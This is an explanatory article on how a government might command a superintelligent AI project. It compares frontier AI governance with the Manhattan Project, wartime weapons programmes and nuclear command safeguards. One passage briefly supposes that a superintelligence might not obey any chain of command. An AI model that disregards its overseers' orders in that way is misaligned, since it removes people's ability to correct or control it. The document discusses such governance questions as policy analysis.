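# Government Command of Superintelligence and the Difficulty of Late Intervention in AI Projects

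## What would it mean for a government to command superintelligence?

Government command of superintelligence is a proposed arrangement in which a state, rather than a private company, decides how to use an AI system far more capable than the best humans. No such system exists yet, and researchers disagree about whether or when one will. The question has become practical because a handful of private companies train the most capable AI models, and some of them openly say that superintelligence is their goal. Such a system might design weapons, break into an adversary's networks or plan a campaign better than any general staff. Unless a government arranges otherwise, a company's management would have authority over a system that could decide a war.

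### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of a skilled human. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Writers often blur the two. For example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a national AGI programme. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would also outdo "the sharpest human minds at every task". That definition is close to one of superintelligence.

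A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Training adjusts a model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the chips to run them can use the model. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. A thief can copy weights over a network without removing the original, so the theft may go unnoticed, but a large data centre is nearly impossible to hide. Everyone Harris and Harris (2025) consulted for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI study, agreed that a national project's energy use would reveal its existence.

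The last term is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. When each generation builds the next, people call it recursive self-improvement. Employees of frontier developers told Harris and Harris that by February 2025 AI was writing as much as half of their company's code, and that they expected three quarters by the end of that year. *The Project* (2024), a chapter of a widely read essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes an extreme version in which a hundred million AGIs work on AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. If anything like that happens, a government that tries to take charge only once it has begun (a late intervention) would face a project that changes from week to week.

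The term "superintelligence" has been easier to misread since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that he had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The new name already had a technical meaning, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for Defense One.

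Trump's order renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but keeps the existing statutory definition, according to the full text the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans have set, so an email spam filter now officially counts as Super Intelligence. The President's science adviser has 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Until then, official names are not evidence that anyone in government thinks superintelligence has arrived. This includes the name of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump has put under his Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The debate about government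 command is about superintelligence in the older, narrower sense.

### Ownership, custody and command

People who call for government "control" of AI may mean ownership, custody, or command. Ownership is legal title, which determines who profits from an asset and who may sell it. Custody is physical or technical possession. Command is the right to direct the asset's use, and a chain of command is the ordered set of people through whom that right passes from the highest decision-maker to those who act.

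A defence contractor can have private owners, technical expertise and custody of a weapon without having command of it. Aschenbrenner uses the example of Boeing, a private company that may sell stealth fighters only to the US government. Boeing's shareholders own the company, its engineers know the aircraft better than any general does, and it has custody of a plane while it is in the assembly hall, but it has no authority to send that plane on a mission. The United States restricts private firms further for nuclear weapons. They help make the components, but none may possess a finished bomb.

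So a state can command what it did not build and whose builder it does not own. Nationalisation, the transfer of a company to state ownership, is one way to get control of an AI project and perhaps a clumsy one. It is more useful to ask which of four powers over the project a government has:

- to inspect it, which means seeing what the developer is building, testing it, and talking to the people who build it
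- to stop it, by halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use
- to hold its weights and compute, and keep others away from them
- to direct its use, that is, to decide what the system does and for whom

With the fighter, government inspectors are in the factory from early on, and the Pentagon can cancel the programme before the air force has received any aircraft. The government can hold and direct the aircraft only after delivery. An AI project could split these powers in the same way. A regulator might be able to inspect and stop the project without ever holding the weights, or a state might hold a sealed copy of the weights but have no say in what the developer does with the original.

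The analogy fails in two ways. First, when the air force takes delivery of a jet, it knows that Boeing no longer has it. A government that receives a model's weights has no such assurance, so holding the model means accounting for every copy, including any that may have been stolen. Second, the operators of a nuclear weapon, according to Harris and Harris, have to decide roughly two things, where to aim and whether to launch. A user can ask an AI system for almost anything, so authority over it would be more like continuously managing a very large staff than having permission to fire.

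A government with all four powers would still depend on the system following its orders. Harris and Harris concede that superintelligence may turn out to be impossible to control in any meaningful way. In that case, the system would not follow the government's orders even if every person in the chain of command did.

### Who holds the powers by default

The researchers who train a private frontier model are the first to inspect it, and they see what it can do weeks or months before anyone else. The government sees what the company chooses to show it. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for work with AI developers, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The order "encourages" developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release, but developers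 can decline without breaching it. Earlier drafts had 90 days, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily establish how much officials learn in practice. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs", and dozens of people on both sides complained to them that company policy teams filter what officials hear. Those interviews predate the June order, nearly all the speakers are anonymous, and some had fallen out with their employers. But because both sides made the same complaint, it deserves more weight than if only one had.

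The power to stop a project lies higher up, with the chief executive, who decides whether a training run goes ahead and whether a model ships, and with the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. People disagree about how effective the board's oversight is. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the function of that company's board "is to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees did not share this view. Aschenbrenner writes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he was back within a week. The episode suggests that a board's legal right to remove a chief executive can have little effect when staff and investors side with him.

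It also suggests that the staff had a veto of their own, since a company cannot train models if its researchers walk out. Automated research would weaken that veto. Aschenbrenner argues that by the time a chief executive could use superintelligence to seize power, AI would have taken over most of his employees' work, so he would not need their cooperation.

Custody is the most complicated of the four. Developers have the weights, but many rent their compute, so the machines on which a model runs may belong to a cloud company with its own staff and security. Insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Outsiders cannot check this. If it is even partly true, developers already lack exclusive custody of their models, and a government that took over from them would inherit the security problem.

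The last power is to direct what the system does. Once a model is on sale, customers can give it instructions within limits set by the developer. Before release, only insiders can. This period matters most here because a company might use its strongest system internally for months before the public sees it. The chief executive formally decides what that system works on, but anyone with access can give it a task. Aschenbrenner complains that AI companies have so few internal controls that an unvetted employee could go rogue without anyone noticing. Automation would further reduce the number of people directing the system, perhaps to one. A researcher, using OpenAI as his example, told Harris and Harris that "at some point the silo might be literally" its president, Greg Brockman.

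### Where the question came from

People inside AI companies were discussing the idea of a state project before anyone proposed it publicly. During a tour of one developer's offices, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend that the US government nationalise frontier AI research. Harris was then preparing an earlier report on AI and national security, published in March 2024. Harris says this was almost a year before the idea reached the mainstream, and that others made the same request.

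The idea reached the mainstream in June 2024, when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had recently fired him, allegedly for leaking, and he had earlier criticised the company's security in an internal memo. He was also an investor in AI, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he had a financial stake in his belief that the technology would become enormously powerful.

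Aschenbrenner's main claim in *The Project*, his chapter on government, is that the US government will not leave superintelligence to a start-up once it understands what one is building. He insists that this is a prediction rather than a recommendation. He expects the government to respond as it did to Covid in the spring of 2020, when officials dismissed the threat until late and then, within weeks, shut the country down while Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. In AI, he expects the trigger to be a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery that China has penetrated the leading companies.

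He expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, "some form of government AGI project" to exist by 2027 or 2028, automated research to take off in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to exist by 2030. He imagines the project as something closer to defence contracting than to literal nationalisation, or as a joint venture in which the leading companies "voluntarily" merge, Congress pays trillions for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. Measured by the four powers, this is close to complete state control, even though the companies survive. He argues that it would be better than the alternative, chiefly because constitutional government has checks that have been tested over centuries, while AI companies have none.

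Two remarks near the end of the chapter set the agenda for much of the later debate. First, Aschenbrenner treats the project as inevitable but its start date as open, and he warns that if the government steps in only at the very end, the result will be far more chaotic and the weights will already be gone. Second, he admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone to how the checks and balances would work or what a sane chain of command would look like, and he does not answer these questions himself.

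Five months later, on 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and cannot bind it, published 32 recommendations. In the first, MeriTalk reported, it urged Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The proposal involved less state control than that name suggests. The Manhattan Project put the atomic bomb under the army, whereas the Commission wanted long-term contracts and funding for leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Such contracts would give the government influence over the companies, but money alone would give it none of the four powers, and the recommendation left open who would command the result. The proposal also ran against the politics of the time, since neither the Trump administration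 nor Congress intended to regulate the industry much, as Axios (2025) observed when it interviewed two of the commissioners.

Gladstone AI's study followed in April 2025, after Harris and Harris had spent a year interviewing more than a hundred people, including special forces operators, intelligence officers, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. They did not predict when a national project would start or say that there must be one. They expected that if the need came, officials would recognise it abruptly and wish they had prepared, and they meant much of their advice to be followed whether or not there was a project. Most of the specialists they asked, including people in government, doubted that a government department could run frontier research from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore proposed a partnership in which companies keep building while the state supervises, focusing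 especially on security, control of the AI and a chain of command loosely modelled on the nuclear one. They insisted that the chain of command be in place before anyone needs it, because if a small group already had superintelligence, it would be hard to make them share it.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure were correct or on track, while most of the political ones were neither. The companies had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, for any such project. The forecast period has begun and runs to the end of 2028, so the forecast can still come true. But the steps Aschenbrenner expected to take several years would have to happen in little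 more than two.

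## How did governments take charge of the atomic bomb and other weapons projects?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, began in university laboratories and ended under an army general. When the army took over, the research already ran on government money, had no customers and had not yet shown that its central idea worked. People who want a state AI project usually cite this history, but those conditions limit its value as a model for bringing superintelligence under government command.

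### From a letter to an Army project

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938. Refugees were the first in the United States to press for a response. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the account the government released in August 1945, says American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they "hardly realized what needed to be done". In the spring of 1939, a small group around the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on fission. Leading Americans and Britons agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused.

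Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the President, presented the letter on 11 October 1939, about two months after Einstein wrote it. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the money, but changed his mind over breakfast the next morning. On 21 October, a new Uranium Committee met under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The government made its first outlay in February 1940, $6,000 for materials for Szilard and Enrico Fermi's experiments at Columbia University.

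Aschenbrenner blames incompetent officials for this slow start, and cites Szilard's belief that they delayed the project by at least a year. He may be right about the delay, but a small grant was not an absurd response, because physicists had doubts too. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. A bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. One instrument using the electromagnetic method as it stood in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to separate a gram.

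The organisation of American uranium research improved before the evidence for a bomb did. In June 1940, with France about to fall, the science administrator Vannevar Bush got Roosevelt's approval for a National Defense Research Committee in less than ten minutes. Bush took over the uranium work and removed the military members from the Uranium Committee. He blocked further publication, as refugee scientists had asked, but also barred foreign-born scientists, including those refugees, from membership. A year later Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, with Bush as its director, reporting directly to him.

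Bush still had little to report. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences panel told him that a bomb could not be ready before 1945. This was a good forecast, but it disappointed Bush, who wanted something useful in the war he expected. In July a second panel could not promise any immediate applications.

The MAUD Committee, a group of scientists that Britain had set up in 1940, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb and that it could be ready in about two years. Aschenbrenner writes that the American committee ignored the British findings for months. That is true of Briggs, who put the papers in his safe, but Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, saw a draft in July 1941 and, according to Gosling, started work immediately.

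On 9 October 1941 Bush took the findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. Roosevelt told him to find out quickly whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but to come back for permission before starting production. Bush sent a further report in November. Roosevelt returned it on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, with a handwritten "OK" and the advice to "keep this in your own safe".

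Money was no longer the obstacle. By May 1942 Bush's scientists had four methods of making the explosive material and no clear favourite, so they recommended pushing all four towards production. That required factories, which the Army Corps of Engineers, unlike university physicists, knew how to build. The army could also provide security. Bush negotiated a handover that gave an army officer overall command and the Corps about $54 million, about 60% of the proposed 1943 budget. His own office kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants.

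The handover went badly at first. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, knew no nuclear physics and put off buying an excellent site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted to buy immediately. Nobody was responsible for settling such disputes. On 17 September 1942 the army brought in Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had secured the site and a higher priority for scarce materials.

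The US government chose a commander and hired a contractor for the atomic bomb project before anyone had demonstrated the chain reaction on which the plutonium plants depended. On 1 December 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to begin design and construction. The next day, Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. On 28 December, Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants, based on a report in which Bush had itemised $500 million.

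It had taken 35 months from Sachs's visit to put Groves in charge. Groves then needed about as long to deliver the bomb.

### The chain of command, 1942 to 1945

Gosling's history and the wartime documents show the following ladder of authority.

| Level | Who | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|
| President | Franklin Roosevelt, then Harry Truman from 12 April 1945 | Whether to build the bomb, on what terms to work with Britain, whether to use it |
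| Top Policy Group | Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, Bush, Conant | Broad policy, from late 1941 |
| Military Policy Committee | Bush (Conant as alternate), General Wilhelm Styer, Admiral William Purnell | Supervision of Groves and choice of production methods, from September 1942 |
| Commander | Groves | Sites, contracts, security, priorities and the timetable |
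| Manhattan Engineer District | Colonel James Marshall, then Colonel Kenneth Nichols | Day-to-day administration and construction |
| Laboratories | Robert Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, Arthur Compton in Chicago, Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, Harold Urey at Columbia | Research and design |
| Contractors | DuPont, Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and others | How to engineer, equip and run the plants |

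The state had complete control of the project, as measured by the four powers. Officers could inspect everything, the President could stop it, the army held the material, and only the government would direct the weapon's use. Yet private companies did much of the building and ran the production plants. Their managers had wide technical discretion but no authority over the weapon. DuPont took a fee of one dollar above its costs for the plutonium works.

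The scientists lost command in 1942 but could still influence decisions. Bush chaired the committee that supervised Groves, which he had set up to give researchers better access to decisions than they had had that summer. Bush and Conant, who both understood the technology, also sat on the Top Policy Group, so they could speak to the Secretary of War without going through Groves.

Groves later wrote that the command channels had no precedent and changed with conditions, but that he always kept authority and responsibility together (reprinted in *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part*, on the blog Isegoria, 2025). He also wanted each member of the project to know his own part thoroughly and nothing else. His security chief, John Lansdale, had an officer in every regional army command who bypassed the local general and reported directly to Lansdale.

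This compartmentalisation extended to the purpose of the work. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee discussed a target and leaned towards the Japanese fleet. Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium, told the nuclear researcher Arjun Makhijani decades later that he had thought Germany was the target until it was close to surrender. Several of the physicists had joined because they feared a German bomb, and they had little chance to object to the change of target because they had not heard about it.

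By the end of the war Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, more than 90% of it on factories and fissile material. The workforce peaked at nearly 130,000. Many of them learned what they had been making when they heard radio reports of Hiroshima.

### Who knew

Gosling calls the secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics. He had funding as long as the White House backed him. Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson. In a footnote, he makes the partly correct claim that Congress and "even the Vice President" did not know about the project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials in a future AI project.

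It is wrong about Wallace, who was Vice President until January 1945. He was briefed on the uranium research in July 1941, sat in on Bush's October meeting with Roosevelt, and attended the Top Policy Group's meeting of 16 December 1941, which Smyth describes. In August 1945, Stimson publicly named him as a member of the policy group in *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson*.

The remark is right about Truman. Roosevelt did not tell him about the bomb after he became Vice President on 20 January 1945, even though Truman had come close to the secret as a senator leading a committee on waste in war production. In June 1943, Stimson telephoned to ask him to leave the project alone. Truman agreed, but in March 1944 he wrote to Stimson to ask for access to the plutonium site near Pasco, Washington, and the War Department refused. Stimson mentioned the weapon briefly on 12 April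 1945, the evening Truman became President. *President Truman is briefed on Manhattan Project* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009) dates his full briefing to 25 April. For the 13 days in between, Truman knew less about the weapon than some of the contractors did.

Less than three months before the first test, Groves estimated that each bomb would have the force of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. He gave this estimate for that briefing in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945).

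At first the War Department paid for the Manhattan Project out of money that Congress had voted for the Corps of Engineers and for "Expediting Production", a vague budget heading. In 1944 officials wanted far more, so they met with the leaders of each house. In Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson says that seven or eight legislators knew about the project. Stimson and Bush went to both meetings, and General Marshall joined them for the one with the House leaders. Officials telephoned one senator an hour before his meeting and told him not to tell even his staff where he was going. The leaders then put $800 million through under the same heading, and Edmondson found no floor debate about it.

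According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024), the historian Barton Bernstein complained that her original article contained errors and mostly repeated what scholars already knew. But a wartime document supports her central point. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) reminded Stimson on 25 February 1945 that he had spoken to the Speaker and other leaders "a year or so ago".

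The memorandum by Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, also shows that the secret was getting out. Besides the leaders, members of the House subcommittee on military appropriations had heard in closed session that a large secret project existed. Other members had heard about it from constituents, since 120,000 people worked on it. Two weeks earlier, Patterson had told another subcommittee that the department had spent $1.2 billion on it, then declined to answer several other questions.

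Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who hunted for waste at military sites, was no longer satisfied and threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson met with him, Groves and two friendlier congressmen, and said that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He then recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which might satisfy him "for the time being", and letting a few trusted members of Congress visit the main sites. According to Statecraft, Engel and a few colleagues eventually toured Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site, after Truman approved the trip.

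Congress had the legal power to stop the project by refusing to fund it, but almost no member knew enough to use that power. By the summer of 1945, most still did not know the bomb existed. The secrecy worked less well against spies. Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) took its count of leak investigations from a then newly declassified volume of the official history. Soviet agents inside the project did more damage than gossip did, and by that summer they had given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

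### Who decided to use the bomb

Britain had a formal veto over American use of the atomic bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill pooled their atomic work and promised never to use the bomb against each other. They also agreed not to use it "against third parties without each other's consent", as quoted by the Office of the Historian at the US State Department. Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson gave British consent on 4 July 1945, at a meeting of the joint committee that the agreement had created.

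Aschenbrenner offers the Quebec Agreement as a model for an alliance of democracies that would build superintelligence together and check one another. The wartime record is weak evidence that such checks would work. The agreement required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb, but Britain was the junior partner and wanted the bomb used, so its power to refuse was never tested. Congress didn't know about the consent rule. Leading senators were appalled when they found out in 1947, and the two governments dropped the rule in January 1948.

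Stimson set up an Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise on the bomb's use and on atomic policy after the war. OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, lists its members as Stimson, Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, officials from the Navy and State Department, and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Congress had no representative on the committee. A scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised it.

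At the meeting of 31 May, Lawrence suggested a demonstration that might persuade Japan to surrender. The others feared, among other things, that the bomb might fail in front of the enemy. They favoured using it against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Executives from DuPont, Union Carbide, Westinghouse and Tennessee Eastman joined the next day, mainly to estimate how long the Soviet Union would need to catch up, a question their engineering experience helped them answer. Stimson took the committee's view to Truman on 6 June, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

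Groves drafted the one-page order to use the atomic bombs, Stimson and Marshall approved it from the Potsdam conference, and General Thomas Handy signed it in Washington on 25 July 1945. It went to General Carl Spaatz, the new commander of the strategic air forces in the Pacific, who had insisted on a written order. Truman knew of the plan and let it go ahead, but no order signed by him has been found.

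Handy told Spaatz to drop the first bomb on one of four cities, as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed a visual attack. As soon as the project staff had more bombs ready, Spaatz was to drop them on targets from the same list. The order delegated these decisions in advance, so nobody had to go back to the President before the second attack. Officers in the Pacific moved that attack two days earlier because of the forecast, and the crew turned to Nagasaki when they could not see their primary target, Kokura.

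On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready to drop about a week later. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that no one was to drop the bomb on Japan without the President's express authority. The same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Wallace, by then Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible.

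The US government had full control of the atomic bomb project for three years before it required the President's specific permission for each use of the bomb. It introduced this rule after the bomb had destroyed two cities, although all the institutions the rule needed had existed since 1942. The later system of presidential launch authority grew out of that decision.

### A bomber and a police chief

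The aircraft that carried the bombs was developed very differently. In January 1940 the Army Air Corps asked manufacturers for a long-range bomber, and Boeing won with the design that became the B-29. The army ordered 250 of them in May 1941, sixteen months before the first prototype flew. Boeing, Bell and Martin assembled the aircraft, largely in plants that the government had paid for. Bell's factory in Georgia alone employed about 28,000 people at its peak, but the total workforce is hard to estimate because so many suppliers shared the work. The B-29 flew its first combat mission in June 1944, nearly four and a half years after the army's request.

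Aschenbrenner calls the B-29 the most expensive defence research project of the war. The usual estimate of its cost is about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb, but that includes building almost 4,000 aircraft. "Research project" is therefore a loose description, although most of the Manhattan Project's money also went on production.

The army feared that each theatre commander would claim the new B-29 bombers for his own campaign, so in April 1944 it put them into a separate Twentieth Air Force, which answered to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington. The government left the manufacturers private and created a special chain of command for the bombers once they were delivered. This worked because a bomber has to leave the factory before anyone can use it in war, so the handover gives the state a clear point at which to take control.

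Stalin approved a Soviet uranium programme in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov ran its laboratory from 1943, but the programme stayed small until the bombing of Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin created a Special Committee with sweeping authority over all atomic work and put Lavrentiy Beria in charge. Beria controlled the secret police, which ran a large part of Soviet intelligence and the prison camps that supplied much of the construction labour.

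State ownership of everything did not settle who should direct the scientists. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, a member of the committee, complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. Kapitsa asked to leave, and Stalin let him go in December 1945. Kurchatov stayed, and Beria insisted on copying the American plutonium design that his spies had obtained, because it had already worked.

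The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Stalin created the committee. There is no reliable figure for the cost. The CIA estimated in 1950 that the programme employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in uranium mines, so the figure is not directly comparable with the American one. The programme's speed is weak evidence that Beria's methods worked, because he knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had a description of one.

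### How far the comparison with AI goes

Private foundations paid for most American fission research in 1939 and 1940. By 1942 the government provided almost all the funding and was the only conceivable customer. There was no bomb industry, and no shareholders expected to profit from one. Arthur Compton was able to gather the reactor research from Columbia, Princeton and Berkeley in Chicago quickly that spring because the same office in Washington was paying for all of it.

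Frontier AI developers have their own investors, customers and data centres, and compete with one another. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list among their open research questions how a US national project could bring in other AI projects, at home and abroad. Groves hardly faced that problem. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, oppose such a project because they think a national race to superintelligence would be unacceptably dangerous. They want governments to build the capacity for an international halt.

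The order of events would also be different. Groves took charge before the first chain reaction and decided from the start who would build what, where and under which rules. A government that stepped in during automated AI research would inherit working systems, buildings, staff and security practices from companies that had chosen them for other reasons.

AI projects also differ from the Manhattan Project in their supplies. Much of the Manhattan Project's uranium came from the Belgian Congo, but 1,200 tons of high-grade ore were already on Staten Island when the government needed them, and Groves built his plants from scratch. Harris and Harris point out that AI chips are largely made and packaged in Taiwan, and that data centres contain Chinese components that might be hiding tools for surveillance or sabotage. They expect that moving these supply chains to the United States would take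 years.

In *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball leans against using either nuclear weapons or the Manhattan Project as an analogy for AGI, though he takes seriously the argument that data centres costing $100 billion or more make the two efforts similar in scale. The analogy seems a poor guide to how a government would acquire an AI project. It is more useful for understanding what happens inside a secret project, where officials can keep a vice president and most of a legislature uninformed without breaking any of their own rules.

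Aschenbrenner's strongest parallel is the timing. American officials spent $6,000 in the first months and committed half a billion dollars less than three years later. Stalin, under a different political system, also moved slowly until a shock and then very fast. But both cases came during a world war or just after it, and they are the ones that succeeded. Gosling notes that German officials never formed a coherent strategy, that Japan could not keep its research a priority as shortages grew, and that Britain lacked the resources to build a bomb alone while fighting for survival. Some governments recognised that a bomb was possible but did not mobilise to build one, so the history doesn't show that an American AI project is inevitable.

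The fast phase in the United States also depended on work done during the slow one. When Roosevelt returned Bush's report in January 1942, he already had a science agency that answered to him, a policy group that included the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff, a way to pay for the work, and the army's agreement in principle to take part. Bush had started putting these arrangements in place in June 1940, when most physicists who had looked at the question still doubted that a bomb would be ready in time for the war.

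## How is command over nuclear weapons kept secure?

In August 1945, Truman ruled that nobody could drop another atomic bomb without his permission. At first, this rule depended entirely on the obedience of the officers who had the bombs. Over the next half-century, American governments added vaults, codes, locks and paired keys, so that the weapons would go off on the President's order and at no other time. No American nuclear weapon has exploded without authorization, partly because of luck.

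### Always and never

Command over nuclear weapons must meet two conflicting demands, which Feaver (2017) called the always/never dilemma in his testimony to a Senate committee, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*. The President must always be able to strike back, even after a devastating surprise attack, because an enemy who thought otherwise would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. The weapons must also never go off by accident or without a proper order, because a single explosion could start a war that ends civilisation. Specialists call the first demand positive control and the second negative control.

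Measures that keep nuclear weapons usable when they are needed often make misuse easier, and measures that prevent misuse can stop the weapons from working when needed. If a president lets commanders fire without asking him, an enemy can't disarm the country by killing him, but a confused or reckless commander could start a war. A lock that needs a secret code stops a thief, but it also stops a loyal crew whose headquarters was destroyed before it could send the code. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that "fails impotent", which does nothing when the president needs it to work.

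He thinks the best balance between the two depends on who the enemies are and what the technology can do. The history of American nuclear command supports this view. Governments repeatedly acted to reduce one danger, found that they had made the other worse, and partly reversed the change.

### Civilian and military custody

The first safeguard was to keep atomic bombs out of military hands. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a new Atomic Energy Commission, made up of five civilians appointed by the President, in charge of making and storing them. The armed forces could have them only if the President ordered a transfer. The Act did not say who could order their use, but according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from President and the Bomb, it gave the President control in practice because the military could not use bombs it did not have.

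Custody mattered because the early bombs had no locks, and whoever held one could set it off. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal raised the military's case for custody with Truman. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of launch authority, Truman told him that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb.

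There was still no written rule about who could order an atomic attack. Two months before the Berlin argument, Secretary of the Army Kenneth Royall had asked for one, warning that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might otherwise act on their own. The National Security Council responded in September 1948 with NSC-30, which reserved the decision for "the Chief Executive". In November 1950 the White House claimed that, "by law", only the President could authorise the bomb's use, but no statute gave him that sole authority. The rule began as Truman's own policy, and lawyers later found a constitutional basis for it.

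In 1951 Truman let the military have complete nuclear weapons for the first time, and it never had more than nine during his presidency. The following year he approved a memorandum that let the Defense Department hold the weapons stationed abroad, and as many at home as it needed to be ready. The department still needed the President's authorisation to use any of them.

Under Eisenhower, civilians gradually lost custody of the weapons. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, so the Commission could keep the core while the air force held the rest. Newer designs had the core permanently sealed inside, so the air force had to hold either the whole weapon or nothing. Planners also feared that a war would begin too quickly for anyone to collect bombs from a civilian store. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the military held about 90% of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons. Physical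 separation no longer protected against misuse, and most weapons did not yet have a lock to replace it.

### Eisenhower's delegation in advance

During the 1950s, officials worried more that nuclear forces would fail to respond to an attack. The United States had almost no early warning and no reliable way to send orders to its forces quickly. Soviet bombers might kill the President or arrive before anyone could reach him. In February 1956, Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack wouldn't use every weapon he had.

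Eisenhower's answer was delegation in advance, which means permitting subordinates to act under stated conditions without asking again. In April 1956 he allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. War plans came to include thousands of these defensive weapons, according to the National Security Archive (2010), a research group that gets government documents declassified. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorisation. By 1959 he had also approved detailed instructions for senior commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

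Burr (2001), who published the instructions after a long declassification appeal, describes several limits on the commanders' authority:

- The attack had to be a major one, such as a nuclear strike on the United States or an assault on a large American force abroad.
- There had to be no time to consult the President, or no way to reach him.
- The permission lapsed as soon as the commander could contact the President or whoever was acting in his place.

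An earlier draft, President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, also limited commanders to the number and size of weapons they needed and required them to report any use to the President immediately.

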